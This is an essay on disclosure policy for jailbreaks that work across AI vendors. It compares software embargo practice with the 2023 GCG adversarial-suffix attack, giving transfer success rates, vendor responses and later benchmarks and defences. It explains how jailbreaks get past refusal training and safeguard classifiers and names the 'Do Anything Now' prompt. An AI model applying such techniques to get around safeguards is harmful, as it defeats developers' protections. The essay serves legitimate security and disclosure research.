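# Publishing attacks that work across AI vendors' models, and the case for staged release

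## How flaws are disclosed, and what an attack on alignment is

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Some jailbreaks work on several companies' products, and a person who finds one has to decide whom to tell, when, and in how much detail. For flaws in ordinary software, the standard practice is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the product's maker privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed date. This practice came out of a dispute more than twenty years old, and it rests on assumptions about what a flaw is and who can repair it, some of which fit jailbreaks badly.

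### How a model comes to refuse

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to continue text by training on a large body of writing, some of it about things a company would rather not help with. Developers then train it on examples and ratings of good and bad answers until it helps with ordinary requests and declines the ones they consider dangerous. Alignment is the wider effort to make a model behave as its developers intend, and an attack on alignment targets this learned behaviour instead of a mistake in program code. The model's refusals come from a tendency learned from a finite set of examples, not from a list of forbidden requests that someone could correct, and that tendency has to cover wording that appeared in none of the examples.

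*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, traces the weakness to training, which only approximates the line between requests to answer and requests to refuse. Better data improve the approximation, but no model generalizes perfectly, so models will misclassify some harmful inputs as requests to answer.

Many developers therefore add safeguard classifiers, separate models that screen inputs or outputs and block dangerous ones. A harmful request then has to get past several systems, and a company can retrain a classifier without retraining the model behind it. But classifiers also raise false alarms. According to CNAS, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it tuned the safeguards to be cautious and accepted that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them. So a company that learns of a jailbreak can't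 block everything that resembles it without turning away many legitimate chemists and security engineers.

The layers hold much better in some cases than in others. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that testers had failed to find a universal jailbreak for one defence in more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, though they did find narrower ones. In April the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a broad jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. The models and defences were different, so the two results don't show a trend. They do fit CNAS's view that defenders can make attacks much harder but can't rule them out.

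### Two meanings of "universal"

CNAS calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works for many different requests, even in unrelated domains. Its example is "Do Anything Now", an early ChatGPT prompt that got the model to answer restricted questions on almost any subject. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared system for reporting AI flaws and uses "universal" for a flaw that can affect many companies' systems at once.

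The range of requests a jailbreak works for and the range of vendors whose models it works on are separate properties. One jailbreak might get a single company's model to answer harmful requests on every topic but fail on all its rivals' models, while another might work on a dozen products but only for one type of request. The terms are clearer if "universal jailbreak" means an attack that works for many different harmful requests on one model, and "cross-vendor attack" (some writers say "model-agnostic") means one that works, with little or no change, on models from several companies. The range of requests mostly affects how much harm a jailbreak could do, while the range of vendors also determines how many companies the finder has to warn.

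An attack transfers when it works on models other than the one it was developed on. Researchers usually measure transfer by the attack success rate, the share of test requests for which the attack obtains the forbidden answer. The rate depends on whether they count every reply that isn't a refusal or only replies that would actually help someone do harm.

Attacks can transfer between models that different companies built separately, generally because the models are built in similar ways. The companies train on heavily overlapping text, use similar methods to teach refusal, and have similar ideas of what a model should refuse. Their models therefore tend to refuse similar requests and to have similar gaps in their refusals. But an attack that works on one company's model can fail on another's, and a classifier can stop an attack in a product even when the underlying model would have complied.

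Ordinary software also has flaws that affect many vendors. CERT/CC's *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (2026) describes a recent case in which several archive tools and packaging systems compared file names in a way that didn't match Apple's file system, so a local attacker could overwrite protected files. Each vendor could find the faulty comparison in its own code, and multiple vendors issued patches. By contrast, vendors affected by a cross-vendor attack on alignment share a way of training models, which none of them can patch.

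### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

The procedure starts before anyone has found a flaw, when a vendor publishes a policy stating what outsiders may test and where to send reports. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) recommends that the policy include a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take action against researchers who test in good faith. The guide, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with the National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British bodies, also advises vendors against blanket non-disclosure agreements.

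A finder then sends a private report. The vendor acknowledges the report, within two or three business days if it follows the guide, and works out how serious the flaw is. Those who know of the flaw now keep it secret for an agreed period, called an embargo. The vendor writes a fix and ideally lets the finder check it. CISA also wants the vendor's developers to look for other flaws of the same class, since a report often describes one instance of a repeated mistake. Finally, the vendor publishes an advisory that tells customers what the flaw is and how to protect themselves. The advisory normally credits the finder, and this credit is a large part of what finders get for waiting.

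When several vendors share a flaw, or one vendor won't answer, the finder can go to a coordinator, a neutral body that passes one report to all affected vendors and publishes an advisory. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC first checks the report, and may decline it for low severity or lack of staff. If it accepts, it contacts the vendor, sets the embargo, helps to develop and test a patch, and alerts companies further down the supply chain, giving them the patch privately where it can. The vendor and the finder see a draft of the advisory a week or two before it is published. If the vendor doesn't respond, CERT/CC sends a reminder and then publishes anyway. The finder can go public at any time.

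CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a standard limit of 45 days between the initial report of a flaw and its public disclosure, whether or not a patch exists. Active exploitation can shorten the period, and a flaw that requires changes to a technical standard or to core parts of an operating system can lengthen it. CERT/CC (2000) announced the rule on a security mailing list in October 2000, and critics immediately called it too slow. "The bad guys don't need 45 days," the security specialist Alan Paller told *Government Technology*. CERT/CC answers in the policy that 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet, and that announcing a flaw nobody is known to be exploiting may not serve the public.

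Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, now publishes each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not it has been fixed. The policy, which Silvanovich (2026) restated in *Policy and Disclosure* on 13 November 2026, no longer allows an extra 30 days for users to install a patch. The 90-day limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

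The reason is that language models have made rediscovery, in which a second party independently finds the same flaw, much more likely, and they let attackers work backwards from a patch to the flaw almost immediately. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives the same reason for cutting the company's disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. The change applies to reports made from 1 January 2027. Both policies cover software flaws, and neither sets a disclosure deadline for jailbreaks.

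The longer an embargo lasts, the more likely it is that an attacker will find the same flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of this is 1% each day. The chance that it has happened is then about 26% after 30 days, 36% after 45 and 60% after 90. At a tenth of that daily rate, the chance after 90 days is under 9%, and a long embargo seems to add little risk. Nobody knows the true rate for a given flaw, which is partly why these limits are round numbers that people argue about. Silvanovich still sees a short-term benefit in delay, and is lowering the limit gradually because vendors warned that a sudden cut would expose users to flaws the vendors had no time to fix.

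### The dispute over publishing everything

Coordinated disclosure falls between two older positions. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes every detail of a flaw at once, whether or not a fix exists, and usually includes working code. For jailbreaks, the equivalent of working code is attack code, which is software or a ready prompt that lets others run an attack without working it out again. Under permanent secrecy, nobody outside a small circle ever learns of the flaw, sometimes because the finder has signed a non-disclosure agreement. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* notes that the results of secrecy are hard to study because the flaws stay hidden. The same guide describes limited disclosure, in which the finder tells users enough to protect themselves but withholds the code or other technical details. This resembles what AI developers came to call staged release.

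The classic argument against publishing everything came from a vendor. Culp (2001) wrote *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* as manager of Microsoft's Security Response Center, after a year in which five computer worms had done damage that Culp estimated at billions of dollars. All five exploited flaws for which step-by-step instructions were already public, and some reused the published code down to the file names. Culp argued that administrators don't need to know how an attack works to install a patch. Culp also argued that publication hadn't frightened them into installing patches, since patches had been available for as much as a year before some of the worms struck, and that vendors would stop being open about flaws if openness always led to attacks.

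The copied code is good evidence that publication made the worm writers' job easier, but it doesn't show how many worms would have appeared without publication. If patches had been out for months, an embargo that ended with the fix would have prevented little, a point Culp doesn't discuss at length. The argument therefore supports withholding exploit details permanently, which would restrict researchers much more than a delay would.

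The security writer Bruce Schneier answered within weeks. *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (Schneier, 2001) accused Microsoft of leading a campaign to restrict information about flaws, and *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a "Damned Good Idea"* (Schneier, 2007) made the fuller argument. Secrecy helps only if attackers can't find flaws for themselves and vendors will spend money on flaws nobody knows about, and Schneier thinks both assumptions are false. He argues that a flaw mostly hurts users, so for the vendor it is a public relations problem, and only once it becomes public. By his account, vendors ignored private reports and sometimes threatened the people who sent them. When researchers announced flaws without details, vendors called them theoretical, and they fixed flaws only after the full details were published. Schneier thinks coordinated disclosure is a good idea, but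 that it works only as long as the finder can credibly threaten to publish everything.

Google's experience supports this to a fair degree. Project Zero (2019), in a Q&A updated in July 2025, reports that its researchers had let vendors choose the disclosure date for over a decade before the team adopted deadlines. During that time, many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Under the deadlines, vendors fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time. There was no comparison group, and vendors may well have been getting faster for other reasons, but the contrast is large.

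Project Zero also defends publishing sample exploit code, arguing that the code usually covers one part of a longer exploit chain and that an attacker would need to do substantial further work to use it. That defence was reasonable for most software flaws in 2019, but it is much weaker for a jailbreak published as a ready-to-use prompt, because anyone who can copy and paste can use it.

### What an embargo is for

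Software embargoes make sense because a fix is coming. The vendor needs some weeks to write it, and once users install it, the published details lose most of their value to attackers. The hardest flaws take longer to fix, and Project Zero allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor design. Even then, the affected companies knew roughly what kind of fix they were waiting for.

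It is much less clear when a cross-vendor attack on alignment has been fixed. A company can train its model against the examples in a report, or train a classifier to catch them, and still not know whether a reworded version would get through. The maker of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can't recall or update copies that have already been downloaded. The flaw may never be fixed to the point where the finder can safely publish.

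Disclosure is harder when a flaw affects many vendors. CISA warns that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that recipients of AI flaw reports don't pass them on by default, so the finder usually has to bring the participants together. The Anthropic, Google and OpenAI forms they examined each accept reports only about that company's own systems. Many AI researchers didn't know the companies' reporting channels existed, and even more hadn't heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC. Many jailbreaks end up on social media instead.

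An embargo might still be worthwhile. It could give companies time to put up partial defences, or keep a ready-made prompt away from people who couldn't have devised one. It could also leave users and other researchers unaware of the flaw for months while attackers find it on their own. If no complete fix is coming, and no single vendor could make one, it is unclear what should end the embargo.

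## The 2008 DNS flaw and what software security learned about embargoes

In 2008 a group of software vendors learned of a flaw in the domain name system (DNS) that none of them could fully repair, and they kept it secret for more than three months while they prepared a partial fix. DNS translates the names people type, such as a website's, into the numerical addresses that computers use. In cache poisoning, an attacker plants a false address in a name server's memory, so that everyone who relies on that server goes to the attacker's site instead of the real one.

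MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008) mentions cases of this kind of attack from as early as 1989, after which engineers gradually made it slow and unreliable. Early in 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky, while looking for a faster way to deliver video, stumbled on a method that worked in as little as ten seconds. It exploited the 1983 design of DNS, which almost every vendor's software followed. Kaminsky's method is the closest software precedent for a cross-vendor attack on AI models, because one technique worked on products that many companies had written separately.

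### A secret meeting and a blunt patch

Kaminsky contacted Paul Vixie, the president of the nonprofit that distributes BIND, the most widely used DNS software. According to *Secret Geek A-Team Hacks Back, Defends Worldwide Web* (Davis, 2008), Vixie told Kaminsky never to repeat the details over a mobile phone, and from then on they used only landlines, encrypted email and meetings in person. On 31 March, sixteen people from Cisco, Microsoft and the main DNS software projects met on Microsoft's campus near Seattle. Some had flown from Europe without knowing why. Kaminsky began by giving them a deadline of 6 August, when he would present the flaw at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas.

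They couldn't repair the underlying design by then. The permanent fix was for name servers to sign their answers cryptographically, which Vixie had already spent years trying to persuade the internet's operators to adopt. The group settled on a stopgap. A name server attaches a random number to each request and accepts only a reply with the same number, but there are just 65,536 possible numbers, so an attacker who gets enough tries will guess right. The patch gave attackers a second number to guess by making the server also vary the port from which it sends each request. Kaminsky (2008), in *Black Ops 2008*, put the odds against a single guess after the patch at between 164 million and 2.1 billion to one. CERT/CC acknowledged in *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008) that the patch could not completely prevent the attack.

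Another advantage of the stopgap was that it revealed very little about the flaw. Attackers often find a flaw by studying the patch for it. This patch blocked several attacks that were already public, and the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein had built the same protection into his own DNS program years before. Someone reading the patch therefore couldn't easily tell which new attack had prompted it. Kaminsky called it "a sledgehammer, by design" in *An Astonishing Collaboration*, a post that CircleID republished. The vendors also agreed to release their patches on the same day, because the first patch released would have given attackers a clue to use against the other vendors' customers.

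CERT/CC then had to find the other vendors. *Responsible Disclosure* (Faber, 2008), CERT's own case study, describes two rounds of messages. The first asked, without giving details, which vendors had written their own DNS software, and the second explained the flaw and the timetable. CERT/CC contacted roughly 150 vendors in all. According to its advisory, it notified Hewlett-Packard and Fujitsu on 21 April, Apple and Debian on 5 May, and Gentoo, a version of Linux, on 6 June, about a month before the release. Force10 Networks first replied that its products were unaffected and later corrected itself.

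Secrecy made the engineers' work harder. Nominum, whose servers carried about 40% of US broadband traffic by Davis's account, let only three senior engineers work on the change and had to deploy it without the usual testing. The group never got a patch for BIND 8, an old version still in use. Instead, it persuaded Yahoo, the largest BIND 8 user it knew of, to commit publicly to abandoning that version.

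An AI company could imitate the DNS patch by making a safeguard classifier stricter across a wide range of requests, which would stop a reported jailbreak without revealing what the report contained. But the DNS vendors had two advantages that such a company lacks. Varying the port blocked almost no legitimate traffic, although the patch did clash with some corporate firewalls. Public tools available by 11 July also let anyone check whether a name server had the patch.

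### From the patch to the leak

On 8 July 2008 the vendors released their patches together. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate publicly for thirty days, and offered a place on stage with him to anyone who worked out the flaw and told him privately.

Many administrators resented this. Changing DNS software can break an organisation's network, and they had to weigh that risk without knowing what they were protecting themselves from. One complained on a security mailing list that they couldn't tell their executives to "trust Dan". Vixie (2008) replied by asking whether they would have preferred the attack published in full on the first day, when it would have been in use before they could patch. Some prominent researchers doubted that there was a new flaw. On 9 July Kaminsky explained it in confidence to three outsiders, including the sceptics Thomas Ptacek and Dino Dai Zovi,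 who both changed their minds.

In *DNS Speculation*, the German researcher Halvar Flake (2008) approved of the secret work with vendors and of withholding the details, but argued that banning public guessing gained no time. Suppose someone with a general security background would need N days to work out the flaw. A talented criminal with money at stake might need a quarter of that. If N is four, the criminal has the attack after one day, and administrators who believe they have a month are worse off for believing it. Public guessing would at least give them an idea of how large N is. Flake then published a guess on 21 July.

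The guess was close. The same day, a full explanation appeared on the site of Matasano Security, Ptacek's employer. Ptacek had prepared it for release alongside Kaminsky's talk. He called its publication an accident and took the page down, but others had already copied it. Two days later, Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing defences, had working attack code. DNS-OARC, an organisation of DNS operators, lists two more attack programs for the following day.

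Kaminsky later conceded much of Flake's point. He told an audience in Japan that the first outsider to find the bug had needed about two days, and that his own attempt to hide it inside the patch had failed. The secret lasted thirteen days because most of the people who worked it out kept quiet. In *Lesson From the DNS Bug*, Schneier (2008) was surprised that it had lasted even that long, given how many people knew, and was certain that criminals had learned it before it became public.

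### What the remaining two weeks would have been worth

The known damage was small. On 29 July attackers poisoned an AT&T name server in Texas and sent its users to a fake Google page that generated advertising clicks. HD Moore, who had helped write the Metasploit code, worked at a company that used the server. In Rapid7's *DNS Attacks in the Wild* (2008), he described the episode as a five-minute annoyance. The attackers stole no data. When Moore tested 19 of AT&T's regional servers, 12 were still unpatched. Faber lists one other incident, at a Chinese internet provider on 21 August. The true number of incidents is probably higher, since the attack left few traces and banks rarely announce thefts.

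Two groups measured how fast people installed the patch. A patched server visibly varies its port, so anyone with traffic records could see which servers had the patch. Faber used such records to estimate that 62% of name servers were vulnerable at the start. The share fell by about ten percentage points in the first week, then by eight points a week, and levelled off at about 25% after a month. By those figures, somewhat more than 40% of servers were vulnerable when the details leaked, and a little under 30% were vulnerable on the date Kaminsky had planned to release them. Keeping the secret for the last sixteen days would therefore have protected perhaps another 15% of servers, a real but modest benefit for the effort that went into secrecy.

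Faber concluded that responsible disclosure had worked, that the long private phase had added minimal risk, and that thirty days between patch and details was enough. But he was assessing his own organisation's work, and a quarter of servers were still open to the attack after the thirty days. In August, Kaminsky said that 30% to 40% of name servers were still vulnerable.

The Austrian measurements also bear on a common argument for full disclosure, that people patch only when published attack code frightens them. Lendl and Kaplan (2008) worked for Austria's computer emergency team, which is part of the registry for addresses ending in .at. For *Patching Nameservers*, they examined the logs of one of the registry's name servers, which showed about 4,000 Austrian machines a day making ten or more requests. By 21 July, the day of the leak, 15% of the regularly active servers had moved from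 unpatched to patched and 66% remained unpatched.

An update by Lendl (2008) covered the next six days, which included the leak, the attack code and much press coverage. Another 5% of servers were patched in that time, slightly fewer per day than before the leak. Weighted by number of requests, the unpatched share fell from 50% to 42%, also a slower daily pace than in the first two weeks. The method needs several days of data before it counts a server as patched, so it may have missed some late reactions, and the most diligent administrators had presumably acted already. Still, there is no sign here that attack code made the other administrators hurry, and Culp had argued in 2001 that it didn't make Microsoft's customers hurry either.

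### Meltdown and Spectre

A longer embargo with more participants proved hard to keep. In June 2017 Jann Horn of Project Zero privately told Intel, AMD and ARM about Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that stem from how modern processors gain speed. Communications of the ACM reports that several other research teams found the problem later. One of them, at Graz University of Technology, finished a working attack on 3 December and emailed Intel immediately. According to The Verge's *Keeping Spectre Secret* (2018), the team waited nine days to hear that Intel already knew. Meanwhile, developers were applying fixes to Linux in public, which Willison (2018) considered the biggest clues to the secret. *The Register* published the story on 2 January 2018, a week before the agreed date.

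The embargo also left out people who could have used a warning. Witnesses told a Senate committee that chipmakers had informed Huawei and other Chinese companies but not the US government (Defense One, 2018). The chipmakers also hadn't told Will Dormann, an analyst at CERT/CC, who said to The Verge that earlier notice would have let CERT/CC publish a more accurate document. His colleague Art Manion called the process "reasonably successful" in MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy*, but thought it should have included more vendors and the government. Each addition would have made a leak more likely, and the embargo had already ended earlier than planned.

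### What disclosure does to vendors and attackers

Single cases can't show what would have happened under a different policy, but several studies have compared large numbers of flaws. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, used records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus to estimate how making a flaw public affects how quickly vendors patch it. On any given day, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. If that daily chance stayed constant, a fix that would have taken 100 days on average would take about 40. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones.

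This supports Schneier's view that publicity makes vendors act. But flaws were not randomly assigned to early or late disclosure, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of flaws that become public early. A faster patch also doesn't necessarily leave users better off, because attackers who read the disclosure can target them for whatever remains of those 40 days.

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) examined whether attackers had exploited software flaws before the flaws were disclosed. They searched records of files on 11 million computers around the world for malicious files that exploited flaws that had since become public. If such a file was on a computer before the disclosure date, attackers had known about the flaw in advance. They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to attacks before disclosure. These early attacks lasted 312 days on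 average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times.

Both sides of the disclosure dispute can use these results. A 45-day or 90-day embargo gives no protection from someone who has been exploiting a flaw for ten months, and users who don't know about the flaw can't defend themselves. But attackers with a secret flaw have a reason to use it sparingly, since each use might expose it, and publication removes that reason. The 100,000-fold increase was the largest the study found, not a typical one, and attackers had already thought all 18 flaws worth exploiting. The figures are therefore weak evidence of what happens to an ordinary flaw when its finder publishes it.

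### How often someone else finds the same flaw

The risk of waiting depends largely on how likely someone else is to find the same flaw, and two studies published in 2017 gave very different estimates of this. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris collected more than 4,300 flaws, mostly from browsers, Android and other heavily studied software, and counted how often independent finders had reported the same one. They estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws have at least two discoverers within a year. For Android, the figure was 20% within 90 days.

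Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits for flaws that weren't public when their owners acquired them. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, they estimated that within a year someone else finds and discloses only about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile. Exploits and their underlying flaws had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years.

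If the daily chance of rediscovery is constant, the Android figure implies about a 20% chance during a 90-day embargo, while RAND's implies about 1.4%. Much of the gap comes from differences in the studies' data. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports to vendors, in products where many people were searching for flaws at the same time, often for a reward. RAND's exploits belonged to people who had chosen them partly because they seemed likely to stay secret. RAND could also count a rediscovery only when someone made it public, so it missed any by governments or criminal groups that kept quiet. RAND's figure is therefore probably too low for the average flaw, and the Android figure is probably too high for flaws that few people are looking for.

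Neither estimate covers what happened with the flaw Kaminsky found. Nobody is known to have rediscovered it in the months before July 2008, but an outsider worked it out within about two days of the patch. From the patch, everyone could learn that a flaw existed and roughly where to look. Announcing that a new jailbreak exists could have the same effect, even without technical details.

### Embargoes when models find the bugs

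Language models have since made it much easier to search for flaws and study patches. On 28 April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for several large open-source projects, asked on the oss-security mailing list whether embargoes still made sense. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) he described an almost unending flood of reports from people using models to look for bugs. He was tempted to assume that anyone could easily find whatever a model had found, and to stop handling such reports privately. He also worried that developers were pasting secret reports into public AI services, whose operators might train later models on them.

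Dahlman (2026) replied the same day that the cost of the discovery matters. Practically anyone can find a bug that a small model can find on a desktop computer, but not one that took Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing to find. He thought leaks through training were a minor concern, because developing a new model takes far longer than the 14-day embargo that list allows. His main argument was that models had become much better at reporting flaws than at writing secure code. He expected reports to arrive faster than anyone could fix the flaws, and thought making every report public would only add interruptions.

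Stanley answered the next day that the private process was already breaking down. His projects allowed embargoes of up to 90 days, but handling so many reports in secret was causing accidental disclosures before fixes were ready. Public reports would let more people help with the fixes. Some colleagues preferred to keep the existing system, and pointed out that searching with a model still takes time and money. Stanley decided to keep embargoes for the time being but avoid them where possible, and to remind colleagues to be careful about using shared AI services on secret reports.

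Project Zero and Anthropic have also shortened embargoes with their new deadlines rather than abandoning them. Project Zero has dropped the extra 30 days it used to give users to install a patch, which was the same length as the grace period Kaminsky asked for in 2008. The vendor still gets some private time to write the fix. But users who take a month to install it, as many did in 2008, can no longer count on attackers needing that long to work out what it repairs.

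## The 2023 adversarial-suffix attack, published with its code

On 27 July 2023, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety and Google DeepMind published an attack that works across vendors' models, and the code to run it. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) named the method greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG computes an adversarial suffix, a string of odd-looking text that, when added to the end of a harmful request, makes a model more likely to answer it.

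Until then, jailbreaking had mostly been manual. Someone had to think of a prompt like "Do Anything Now", and a company could block that prompt once enough people were using it. GCG could produce new suffixes automatically and without limit. GCG needs access to a model's parameters, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't release for their chatbots, so the researchers computed the suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two small open-weight chatbots, and tried them on the commercial models.

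### How well the suffixes transferred

The test set contained 388 harmful requests, and the researchers counted any reasonable attempt to comply as a success. They reported these attack success rates:

| Model | Request alone | Best short suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (Anthropic) | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
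| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

In the last column, the attacker gets four tries at each request, one with each of three short suffixes and one with all three joined. PaLM 2's replies varied between attempts, so the researchers collected eight replies per attempt and counted a success if any complied. Its 66% success rate therefore allows for up to 32 replies per request. The paper's text gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, slightly higher than the figures in its table.

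Early scores of this kind were probably too high. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared several scoring methods with the judgement of three experts. A word-matching rule from the 2023 paper agreed with the experts only 56% of the time and labelled 64% of the harmless replies as jailbreaks. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that judging replies by their opening words substantially overstates the attack's success. Zou and colleagues also allowed for human judgement in their scoring, so it is hard to know how much of this error is in the table.

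The researchers had a plausible explanation for why OpenAI's models did so badly. Vicuna's makers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies, and attacks on image classifiers were already known to transfer especially well between a model and others trained to copy it. If the researchers were right, a company's exposure depended partly on what outsiders had done with its model's output, which the company could do little about. Claude 2 resisted the attack almost completely, perhaps because its chat interface seemed to filter some requests before they reached the model. The researchers doubted that such filters would stay effective for long, and they got a harmful answer out of Claude 2 by combining the suffix with some manual preparation.

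### A few days' notice

Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, but they don't give the date in their paper. Metz (2023) reported in *The New York Times* that they had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI "earlier in the week". The paper came out on a Thursday, so those three companies had a few days' notice at most. CERT/CC's standard limit is 45 days between notifying vendors and disclosing a flaw, and the DNS vendors had more than three months in 2008.

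The suffixes also transferred to open-weight models such as Falcon and Pythia, and in several cases succeeded almost every time. Neither model's maker is on the paper's list of companies warned. A warning would have done little to protect the copies people had already downloaded.

The researchers released the full method, the code, a collection of test requests called AdvBench, and a website showing successful attacks. They left the most dangerous passages out of the replies they showed, and chose website examples they judged relatively harmless. According to Metz, they also held back some of the suffixes to prevent widespread misuse. Withholding them protected very little, because anyone who could run the code could make more. It may have kept working suffixes from people who could only copy and paste, but the *Times* printed one in its report.

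On their website, Zou and colleagues justified releasing everything else mainly by arguing that "any dedicated team" that wanted harmful content from a language model would eventually discover the techniques. These were straightforward to implement, they wrote, and had appeared in similar forms before. They also expected the release to do little harm for "the time being", since handmade jailbreaks were already easy to find, but they thought the risks would grow as models began to take actions on their own.

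### How the companies and the press responded

OpenAI thanked the researchers for disclosing the attack and told the *Times* it was working to make its models more robust. Anthropic said it was looking for ways to stop such attacks and that "there is more work to be done". Google said it would keep improving Bard, its chatbot at the time. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's blog post *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks* (2023), *The Register* reported that a Google researcher had acknowledged the finding but said Bard didn't reproduce the paper's examples. Zico Kolter, a co-author of the paper, replied that there was "some randomness involved", which fits how the team had scored PaLM 2.

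Knight (2023) reported in *Wired* in August that all three companies had blocked the specific exploits in the paper but had no general defence. Kolter sent the magazine new suffixes that worked on both ChatGPT and Bard, and said the team had thousands more. Somesh Jha, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who also worked for Google, told Metz that the paper was "a game changer" that could make the industry rethink its safeguards.

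Others blamed open-weight models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #17* described the attack as another risk Meta had created by letting anyone download its LLaMA models, since attackers could study them to attack other companies' products. The centre was not neutral, as some of the paper's authors worked there. But the point matters for disclosure, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could not withdraw the open-weight models that anyone could now use to compute attacks against their products.

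A longer embargo might have given vendors time to add a partial defence. A few days were apparently enough to block the exact strings, and nobody expected a complete fix. But in August and September 2023, other researchers proposed filters that reject text too unnatural for a person to have written. When Chao and colleagues tested such a filter, it cut GCG's success rate from 47% to zero on GPT-3.5 and from 80% to 3% on Vicuna. This defence against GCG takes little compute and appeared within about six weeks, roughly the length of a CERT/CC embargo.

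A 45-day embargo might have let the companies install such a filter before the code came out. But outside researchers proposed the filters after the attack was public, and under an embargo the companies' own staff would have had to think of them. On Vicuna, the filter also made almost no difference to the three other attacks in the same test, and on GPT-3.5 the strongest of them still succeeded 61% of the time. Chao and colleagues hadn't tried to adapt GCG to get around the filter.

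### A standard test for models and defences

Researchers quickly adopted the code to measure how well models resist attack. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which Zou and Wang co-wrote, used it in the first large comparison of automated attacks, testing 18 methods against 33 models and defences on 510 harmful requests. Earlier papers had tested attacks in at least nine different ways, and the length of the reply being scored could alone change the attack success rate by up to 30%, so nobody could reliably say which attack was strongest.

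HarmBench's results were more mixed than the 2023 paper might have suggested. Every attack had a low success rate against at least one model, and every model did badly against at least one attack. Robustness varied much more between model families than between large and small models in the same family, which suggested that training matters more than size. By contrast, *The Resurgence of GCG* found that the 2023 attack succeeded less often as models got larger.

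JailbreakBench, released in April 2024, was even more open. Chao and colleagues published the attack prompts, including the GCG suffixes, along with the models' replies. They complained that many jailbreak papers could not be reproduced because researchers had withheld prompts or code. They showed their results to leading AI companies before publishing, and within two months the Google team behind Gemini 1.5 was among those using the benchmark.

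They defended publishing the prompts by arguing that most attack code was already public, that much of the harmful information was available through search engines, and that developers could train models on the prompts to make them safer. The first argument is the weakest, because each newly published attack makes it more persuasive, whether or not that attack should have been published.

Researchers still regularly use the original code. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) runs it with the default settings as a baseline. *AnchorRep* (2026), which proposes a defence against transfer, uses it to compute suffixes on 20 models and tests them on others. Without the shared code, each group would have had to write its own version, and their results would be harder to compare.

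### Defences that passed the test

Defenders also used the attack for adversarial training, which means attacking a model while training it and teaching it to refuse the attacks that work. GCG was slow for this, since it took about 20 minutes on a data-centre processor to find an attack for a single request on a small model. Mazeika and colleagues instead kept a pool of 180 attacks and updated a few of them at each step, which let them finish the training run in 16 hours on eight processors.

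GCG succeeded against the resulting model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B, one of the most resistant open-weight models. This defence, which came from public attack code, also reduced the success of every other attack tested, though it helped less against attacks unlike GCG. The model scored slightly lower than a comparable one on a test of general ability, 6.0 against 6.5.

The limits of this approach became much clearer in 2025, when Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and Carlini had both worked on the 2023 attack, and by 2025 they worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others were meant to stop prompt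 injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else.

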